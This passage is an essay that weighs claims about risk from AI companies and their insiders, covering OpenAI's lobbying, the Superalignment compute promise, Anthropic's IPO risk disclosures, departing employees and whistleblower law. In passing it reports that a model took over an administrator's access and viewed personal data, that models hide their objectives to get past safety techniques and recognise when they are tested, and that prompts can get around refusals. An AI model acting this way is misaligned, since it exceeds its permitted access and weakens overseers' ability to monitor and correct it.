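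OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is harder to defend. On March 31 its staff showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features and said that a model could be told to refuse requests for information on how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that the right prompts could get around such refusals. In May, Altman asked the Senate for licensing and also told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

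Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, found the 2022 paper confusing for another reason. He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum. If OpenAI already took those measures, such a law would mainly have added paperwork and removed the company's freedom to stop taking them.

### Two Californian bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if they neglected precautions and a model did enormous damage. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill and warning that the most powerful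 models might soon pose severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Here insiders and their employers gave the same politician opposite advice at the same time. But the signatories were a small, self-selected part of the companies' staff, so the letter doesn't show what most insiders believed.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop the state's power to punish a company before any catastrophe had happened, and to rely on liability afterward. The year before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10–25%. Lawsuits would do little good after a catastrophe of that size. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a science for detailed rules, which is a fair point, but it was still asking for less regulation than his forecast seemed to warrant.

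California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic supported, became law in September 2025. It kept the transparency requirements of an earlier bill, SB 1047, without its liability provisions, and it also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European standards as having complied with California's.

Companies can fairly reply that opposing one bill isn't opposing all rules, but this defence gets weaker each time they use it. Suppose a sincere supporter of regulation would object to 40% of the bills legislators write, and a company that wants no rules would object to 90%. One objection then multiplies the odds that a company wants no rules by 2.25, and three unrelated objections multiply them by about 11. OpenAI objected to the high-risk category in Europe, to Senate Bill 1047 and to federal approval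 before release. These objections partly reflect the same worry about delays, so together they multiply the odds by less than 11.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would have four years to find a way to control superintelligence. The company admitted that no solution existed yet. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

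About ten months later, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received close to 20%. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately respond to its request for comment. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

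How badly OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised, and one of Fortune's sources said the team never found out. The team got at most a tenth of what it was promised if the promise meant 20% every year, and at most two-fifths if it meant 5% a year for four years. The source said it could even have meant 1–2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. In that case, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team, because 14–17% wasn't due until the fourth year.

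These accounts come from anonymous people, some of whom may have felt cheated, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing a figure. OpenAI described the danger quite starkly when it launched the team, but it exaggerated what it was doing in response, and that can reassure people just as well as a low estimate of the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's listing documents have been public since October 26, 2026, so readers can compare what the company tells the public with what it tells investors, who might sue it. The same comparison isn't yet possible for OpenAI, because the draft that Wehner reported in June was filed confidentially. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its annual report for 2023 that AI could harm privacy, employment and human rights. It didn't warn them about extinction, although Hassabis had signed the extinction statement that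 year.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly listed shares can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Executives who sign the document can also be liable. American law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. An essay that Amodei wrote before the listing carried much less legal risk.

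Liability makes companies careful about facts but generous with warnings. A company may have to pay for a risk it left out, while listing a risk that never materializes costs almost nothing. A company that put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and one that put it at 20% would probably both mention it, so the mention is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. (Nor would the threat of lawsuits do much to make a company disclose extinction in particular, since nobody would be left to sue.)

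The length of the warnings is also a poor guide to the danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, even though hardly anyone thinks quantum computers will cause human extinction.

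Anthropic's statements about things that have already happened deserve much more weight. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet because the company had allegedly presented a security problem as only a possibility after discovering it. Anthropic's lawyers would have known about that ruling. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models, and Mills reports that in one of them a model took over an administrator's access and viewed someone's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

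An accurate statement can still make a danger seem mild. Mills reports Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. That is consistent with Anthropic's September analysis, but an investor who read only that statement would miss the analysis's more worrying conclusion, that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

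On the larger dangers, the filing is noticeably calmer than Anthropic's own people.

| Subject | In public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade | "Concerns have been raised" that advanced AI could pose existential risks without appropriate safeguards |
| Speed | Amodei warns of a swarm of agents taking over the internet within 6–12 months | Models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures |
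| Slowing down | Amodei promises to take "as long as is necessary" | Beyond embedded evaluators, pacing has to cover the whole industry, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| AI that builds better AI | Amodei wants a waiting period before companies use a new model this way | Central to the business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic is downplaying the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. It attributes the concerns partly to people "within our organization", which covers Hubinger without committing Anthropic to his figure. Before the filing, The State of AI had pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, its own head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the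 world?* had also drafted a blunter warning, with "no guarantee" that the products would not bring about the collapse of civilization.

Some of the gap has an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have no agreed probability of extinction to report. The disclosure law also concerns losses to shareholders, so an accident that killed thousands of people belongs in a prospectus mainly because of the lawsuits and regulation that would follow. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus for people who aren't investors.

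The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. Max Tegmark, a safety campaigner quoted by Direct Message News, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Mowshowitz points to the filing, where Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Both messages can be sincere, but someone who read only the essays would underestimate how hard Anthropic is pursuing self-improving AI.

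Anthropic may have understated to investors how willing it was to slow down. Eleven days after trading began, it postponed a training run and paused general releases on its own. Either it had changed its plans since October or it had not told shareholders everything it was prepared to do. Its warnings didn't stop the shares from closing 17% above the offer price on the first day, so the fear that frank warnings drive investors away may be exaggerated, at least for warnings this vague.

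Anthropic says it has always been transparent about risks and, according to City AM, points to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. It has a good case, since it published the Mythos 5 transcript and a long analysis of its models' recklessness when Senate Bill 53 required neither. But it can shorten, delay or stop such voluntary reports, and they contain less about what its leaders expect than about what its models did.

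### Overstating power and understating failings

A company can exaggerate its models' abilities while understating their danger. It gains by overstating what its models can do, because customers pay for capable models, and by overstating how well it controls them. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI told European officials that its approach to reducing risks was "industry-leading", and its promise to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured made its safety work look larger than it was.

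Companies have an incentive to play down the danger when they describe their own mistakes. According to daily.dev's summary, *The New Yorker*'s investigation found that Altman had treated hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, as part of the product's "magic", and that board members considered the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete. If a company can present a defect as part of a product's appeal, it is unlikely to report that defect frankly.

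The direction of the bias is less clear for claims about AI in general. An executive might exaggerate the chance of extinction to look important or understate it to look sensible, and the choice may depend on the audience. Listeners can be more confident when correcting for bias in a company's account of its own safeguards than in its chief executive's estimate of extinction risk.

These opposing biases don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a company announces that its new model could carry out a certain cyberattack in 20% of attempts, but that its safeguards block 99% of them. Attackers would then succeed 0.2% of the time. If the model could really carry out the attack in only 10% of attempts, but the safeguards block only 95% of them, attackers would succeed 0.5% of the time. The company would have overstated the model's ability but understated its danger by a factor of two and a half.

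## What departing employees gave up and what they revealed

One view is that people who have left AI companies are the best witnesses available, because they keep most of an insider's knowledge but have less to lose by criticizing the company than current employees do.

Some of those reasons remain after people leave. Departing employees normally keep their vested shares, so they may still get richer if their old company does well. Most have also promised to keep its secrets, and many offer only an opinion when they go, whereas a whistleblower discloses non-public information about wrongdoing or danger.

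### Six departures

| Who left, and when | Access | Cost | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Senior researcher for ten years, part-time | Probably small, since he was 75 and had sold a company to Google | Won a Nobel Prize and kept warning about AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Researcher on governance for two years | Risked most of his family's wealth | Founded a non-profit that forecasts AI progress |
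| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Researcher on the Superalignment team | Lost his job | Published a long paper on superintelligence and started an investment fund |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | Gave up a senior post | Joined Anthropic the same month |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of one safety research team | Gave up any unvested shares nine months before the listing | Planned to write poetry in Britain |
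| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher for two years, partly on pricing | Gave up her job and any unvested shares | Junior fellow at Harvard |

Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about risk, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He revealed no secrets about the company and said it had acted responsibly. One of his main arguments is that many copies of a digital network can pool what each has learned, which human brains can't do. People can assess that argument without having worked at Google, so his case is weak evidence that departing employees are valuable for their inside knowledge.

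Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders can't easily check a claim about culture, but he also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune's sources later supported this, saying the team never received close to the 20% share it had been promised, though some of them may have worked for him.

Aschenbrenner had told OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before, and that the company had told its staff but not the public. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the report supports Aschenbrenner's general worry but doesn't show that anyone stole a model.

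Sharma disclosed nothing that anyone could check. He wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Futurism called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He had led a research team at Anthropic, which he joined in August 2023 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, so he presumably knew a good deal. But Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he planned to "become invisible", so he is unlikely to have written the letter to launch a new career.

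Hitzig resigned the week OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in a *New York Times* essay that DT Next republished. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, put them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. She expected the first ads to follow these rules and later ones to break them, because the company would come to depend on the revenue. Much of her evidence was public, such as Facebook's record of abandoning privacy promises, but her prediction is useful because anyone who uses ChatGPT can check it.

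### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to Piper's report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing even their vested equity.

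Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox obtained a leaked copy of Kwon's message, and the blogger Hasnain quotes it from Vox.

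Vox then published the documents. In its exit letter, OpenAI told people with vested units, its version of shares, that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep those units. In two cases Vox reviewed, the company gave people only seven days to decide. Kwon had signed the exit letter, and Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the signatures suggested that Altman did know.

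OpenAI soon wrote to former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce their promises to stay quiet.

The documents settled most of the argument, because readers could see the threat in OpenAI's own words and no longer had to trust Piper's anonymous sources. None of the published documents shows the company carrying out the threat, which is consistent with Altman's statement that it had not. Whether Altman knew about the threat is less certain, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read.

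Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of such practices. He did so in a declaration to a federal court, filed alongside a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lying to a court is a crime, so the declaration deserves more weight than a social media post. But by then Markov had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

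The agreements also make it harder to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that a particular person had left with serious concerns. If worried people speak out 60% of the time and contented people never do, that person's silence should lower the estimate to about 15%. If the agreement cuts the 60% to 5%, silence should lower the estimate only to 29%. Outsiders who didn't know about the agreement would have lowered their estimate to about 15%, and the people who signed it had promised not to mention it.

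Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, said almost nothing critical in public when he resigned in May 2024, even though he had earlier sent board members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He confirmed sending the memo in October 2025, while testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose equity that he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep the equity, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is about as strong evidence of sincerity as an employee can give, though it doesn't show that he was right. He was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined, so even he could share his opinion of the company much more freely than his evidence.

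### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the group feared were not yet regulated.

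The signatories asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked them to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last request was the most ambitious, because it would sometimes let an employee decide that the public needed to know a company's secrets.

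Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathized with the signatories but found their accusations thin. Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, had made only one specific complaint to *The New York Times*. According to him, some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

Platformer noted that confidentiality agreements could explain why the accusations lacked detail. If so, the lack of detail is only weak evidence that the signatories had nothing worse to report. But the agreements don't support the accusations either, since someone with no evidence could give the same explanation.

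The complaint about Bing was substantially right. Microsoft later told the newspaper that it had run a small test using an early version of the model before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Nobody suggested that the test had hurt anyone, but Kokotajlo had contradicted Microsoft on a point of fact, and Microsoft had to correct itself. That is a good reason to trust him about what happened at OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to trust his forecasts.

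### When a change of mind is evidence

Many departing employees describe a change of mind. In *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, the philosopher Elise Woodard (2025) asks why a change of mind should influence anyone else, since hearing about it provides no new argument. She answers that people who reverse a considered judgement have usually given the question more thought, corrected a mistake or found something new, so their change suggests there is evidence the listener hasn't seen. She thinks the listener should usually investigate rather than simply adopt the new opinion.

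That advice is hard to follow when the evidence is inside a company. People can read a philosopher's reasons for converting to pragmatism, but they often can't see what made an OpenAI researcher lose faith in the company.

It also matters which opinion changed. Woodard cites Annette Baier's point that you can't change your mind about something until you have made it up. Kokotajlo and Hitzig both changed their minds about OpenAI. Kokotajlo said he left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Hitzig had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but came to think OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Kokotajlo was already worried about AI when he joined, so his departure is much better evidence about how the company was behaving than about the probability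 of extinction.

Hinton did change his mind about AI itself. He had thought general AI was decades away and now thinks it could come much sooner. He also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, which few people would want to admit. This makes him resemble the figure in DiPaolo's *The word of a reluctant convert* (2018), someone who resisted a conclusion before accepting it. Critics can't easily accuse Hinton of failing to understand neural networks or of always having disliked them. But DiPaolo also finds that people who never converted make better advocates in some respects.

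In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) proposes asking whether an expert's change of mind seems to rest on evidence and whether the expert seems free of bias. His examples are the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted climate change before accepting that humans were causing it, and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who came to suspect that an alien craft might have entered the solar system. Loeb's willingness to put up with ridicule could mean that he had good evidence, but Bennington points out that it could also mean he enjoyed the attention.

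Hinton was already famous, so a desire for attention is a weaker explanation in his case. But he has less evidence than Muller, whose team had reanalysed temperature records in work that other scientists could repeat. Models improved faster than Hinton had expected, which supports his change of mind about timing, but no comparable records show how often more intelligent systems destroy their makers.

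Woodard gives extra weight to changes of mind that require sacrifice, but she adds that sacrifice alone is an unreliable signal, because someone who joins a cult may also give up a great deal and gain friends and a sense of purpose in return. A researcher who leaves an AI company for the AI safety community may gain the same things, so counting only the lost shares could overstate the sacrifice.

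Woodard also warns against reading too much into the fact that converts rarely go back. When asked why pupils of other schools became Epicureans while Epicureans never left, the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus replied that men may become eunuchs, but a eunuch never becomes a man. Someone who has publicly called an employer reckless can't easily ask for the job back, so their continued criticism adds little to what they said when they left. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI without denouncing it, has since joined its board.

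### Reasons to discount people who leave

Some employees leave angry. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The same is true of Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking. He says he only shared a safety planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

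A grievance gives a former employee a reason to exaggerate, but bad conduct by a company would also cause grievances. Discounting everyone who leaves angry would exclude many of the people who have the most to report.

A new job with a competitor creates a clearer conflict of interest. Leike's criticism of OpenAI helped Anthropic, which he joined within weeks, and he may have expected to go there when he wrote it. Dario Amodei is the most extreme case, because he left OpenAI in 2020 to found its main rival. His notes from OpenAI, described by *The New Yorker* and summarized by Tech Brew, are more persuasive than anything he could say about the company now, because he had no rival company to promote when he wrote them. OpenAI had promised that if another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that developer and help it instead.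 According to the notes, Amodei discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing that Microsoft could veto OpenAI's merging with such a developer. The terms of the investment could confirm or refute this claim.

Aschenbrenner exchanged one financial interest in AI for another. His 165-page paper predicted very rapid progress, and his fund invests in companies that would profit from it, so he gains if investors believe his forecast, whether or not they believe his warnings about the danger. But he has also backed that forecast with money, which many confident forecasters never do.

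Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI five months before it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, so he has no first-hand experience of how the company tested GPT-6. If insiders are typically one to three months ahead of the public on a new model, they lose that lead soon after they leave. Their knowledge of how executives treat promises stays useful much longer, especially while the same executives are in charge.

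### The people who stay

Employees who are content rarely announce that they are staying. Suppose two companies each employ 2,000 people, and that 2% of staff at the first and 20% at the second think their employer is reckless. If one in 40 of those critics resigns publicly each year, outsiders will see one resignation at the first company and ten at the second. A single public resignation would therefore be unsurprising at either company, and outsiders could learn a lot from the number of resignations only if they knew how often critics resign.

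Journalists also distort the picture by choosing which departures to report. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two co-founders of Musk's xAI also left, and reporters described a wave. Manthorpe (2026) found in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* that the departures had little in common. Hitzig objected to advertising, Sharma wrote about values, and the people leaving xAI didn't give detailed reasons. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge told Manthorpe that the wave was partly an illusion, because AI resignations had become more newsworthy. He also thought that heated debates within the companies might be leading more people to quit.

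The rate of departures is more informative than individual stories. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024, a figure Fortune (2025) repeated. If a fifth of an ordinary team leaves each year, losing nearly half within months needs some explanation. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, but the company could have corrected his figure. Instead, it told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

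Even if the departure rate was high, people could have left because OpenAI was neglecting safety, because Anthropic offered them better research jobs, or because their friends had gone. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated, but these colleagues had argued about the same leaders for months, so their accounts were not independent.

Current staff occasionally speak in large numbers. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. That seems to be strong evidence that they didn't share the critics' view of him, although Platformer points out that their equity could also be worth millions if the company stayed on its commercial course. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's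 co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Signing was therefore much safer than it had been for the thirteen people behind the 2024 letter, but the larger group is also better evidence of what ordinary employees think.

### Which disclosures the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies can't use contracts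 to prevent these reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for them.

SB 53 wouldn't have protected most of the statements described above. It covers reports to officials and colleagues, while Leike, Sharma and Hitzig addressed the public. Manipulative advertising would probably fall outside its definition of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing might qualify today if the missed review violated the company's published safety framework, which the law requires developers to follow. But the law might not have covered him, because he worked in governance.

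The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider range of people and reports. As introduced, it covers reports of breaches of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second category addresses the "Right to Warn" letter's complaint that something can be dangerous without being illegal. The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to officials and managers, but not posts on social media.

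EU law gives some protection to employees who go public. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff. They can report within the company or to the authorities, and the European AI Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025. They can go to the press if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. The directive generally does not cover dangers that involve no breach of the Act.

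Now that Anthropic is a listed company, another set of American laws applies to it. Employees of listed companies are protected if they report that their employer is misleading shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company had misdescribed its safety tests to investors could therefore have better protection, and more to gain, than one who only thought its next model was dangerous. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, report that in economic theory such rewards give a stronger incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

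### More testimony, at a lower price

Legal protection leads more people to report wrongdoing, including some with poor evidence. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this in a laboratory experiment. Critics of such laws had worried that unproductive employees would make false reports, presumably because protection would make them harder to fire. When participants only had to believe they had seen wrongdoing to get protection, they made more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. A stricter rule that based protection on facts instead of beliefs reduced these problems.

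But a strict rule would work badly for AI, because a researcher who fears that a model will become uncontrollable can't prove it beforehand, whereas an accountant can often show that money is missing. SB 53 and the European directive both protect people who have reasonable grounds for a belief that turns out to be wrong. That seems the right choice if the aim is to hear about dangers before they cause harm, but it means investigators must sort through more mistaken reports.

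Suppose that 50 employees have good evidence of a danger and another 200 merely dislike the management. Without protection, 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second come forward, so five of the six reports, or 83%, are well founded. With protection, the rates rise to 60% and 10%, and investigators receive 30 well-founded reports and 20 unfounded ones. The share of reports that are well founded falls to 60%, but investigators receive six times as many well-founded reports.

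This trade-off is good for a regulator who can check all 50 reports, but less obviously good for a newspaper reader who can't check any and has been using the speaker's sacrifice as a guide. Woodard notices the same tension when she considers making it easier for people to change their minds, since such changes are persuasive partly because people give something up to make them.

Protection would also make employees' silence more reassuring. If three employees have independently seen evidence of a serious danger and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 73% chance that nobody will. If protection raises each person's chance to 60%, the chance that all three stay silent falls to about 6%.

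## The resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026

Jacob Coxon was less senior than Jan Leike and far less famous than Geoffrey Hinton, but many more people saw his resignation than theirs. Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him within about a day. Critics examined his work history, finances and contacts almost as quickly.

### What he wrote

Late on September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage when a model learns general knowledge and skills from huge amounts of text. The announcement was his first post on X, and he had never spoken publicly about fearing AI, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*.

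In a thread of seven posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing irresponsibly toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic understood them but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

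Coxon thought no private company should be taking that gamble. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but he said preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

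The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). That is about 28 times as many as Leike's 2024 resignation post received. Lichtenberg puts Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation post at roughly one million views. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, so far fewer people will have read all seven posts.

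### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, as Stanciuc reports.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building, and that researchers could only nudge AI systems toward better behaviour. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

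Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as a terrible blunder, while others saw it as calculated fear marketing a few weeks before a stock listing. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan fits poorly with the marketing theory, since it does little to promote the company's next product. Anthropic's official statement, which praised the company's safeguards, was much closer to ordinary marketing.

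According to paddo, Dario Amodei then told CNN on September 13, the day after he published his first essay on pacing, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Comparing the essay with Coxon's thread, paddo finds that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. Amodei also left Anthropic to set its own pace, although Coxon didn't want private companies deciding when to enter the race's final stage.

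paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It certainly cost little, since he had been giving alarming odds in public for years, and contradicting Coxon would have meant contradicting Hubinger too. The second half of the complaint looked better in September than it does now, because Anthropic has since postponed a training run and paused general releases. Nothing on record shows that Coxon's resignation led to either decision.

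### How long he was there

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months (*Scoop*, 2026). paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and adds that critics put his time there at six weeks. A July start is consistent with six weeks but not with four months, which would mean he started in early May. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date.

Even if the longest of these figures is right, his first post was a little misleading. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is true of the two together, but a reader could easily assume he had spent a long time at each. Fortune ran a headline about what he saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he started in 2023 and worked on projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s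 Media Tour Has Begun*.

His short stay makes him a weaker witness to how Anthropic makes decisions. Even if he arrived in May rather than July, he can't have watched the company handle many releases, and he may have mistaken one anxious summer for its normal state. But four months is long enough to learn what his colleagues fear, particularly if they talk about it as freely as Hubinger does.

### What he worked on

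Coxon worked on making models more capable rather than safer. Pretraining researchers don't need to know which alignment methods work or how quickly those methods are improving, so his opinion that the companies are attempting to "speedrun alignment" deserves less weight than the same opinion from Hubinger or Marks.

As a pretraining researcher, Coxon was also well placed to see how fast models were improving, and he had daily experience of how they behave. He told Axios that models know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them now. OpenAI later reported something similar about GPT-6.2 Astra.

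Coxon was also criticizing his own field, asking for limits on the kind of work he was trained to do. An alignment researcher who asks for more caution, by contrast, is asking for more resources for alignment research.

### A warning without documents

The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he offered no proof of specific negligence. Forlini (2026) agreed in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She wanted screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and complained that Coxon named no dangerous project to shut down and suggested no new laws.

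The complaint about laws is a bit unfair, because Coxon did mention a temporary ban, although he didn't say who would impose it or how. The complaint about evidence is right, because Coxon himself said he was revealing no secrets, according to Gizmodo. He was a departing employee with an opinion and some testimony about his colleagues, although Axios called him a whistleblower in the headline of its interview.

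Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He said he was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That makes the claim that Anthropic was not "acting responsibly" sound less like a report of misconduct than a judgement that joining the race was itself irresponsible. Readers who took it as a report of misconduct would have had to find the interview to learn otherwise.

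But the concession makes the rest of his testimony more believable. Someone who wanted to damage Anthropic could have left it out, or hinted at terrible things that a confidentiality agreement stopped him from describing.

### Did somebody stage it?

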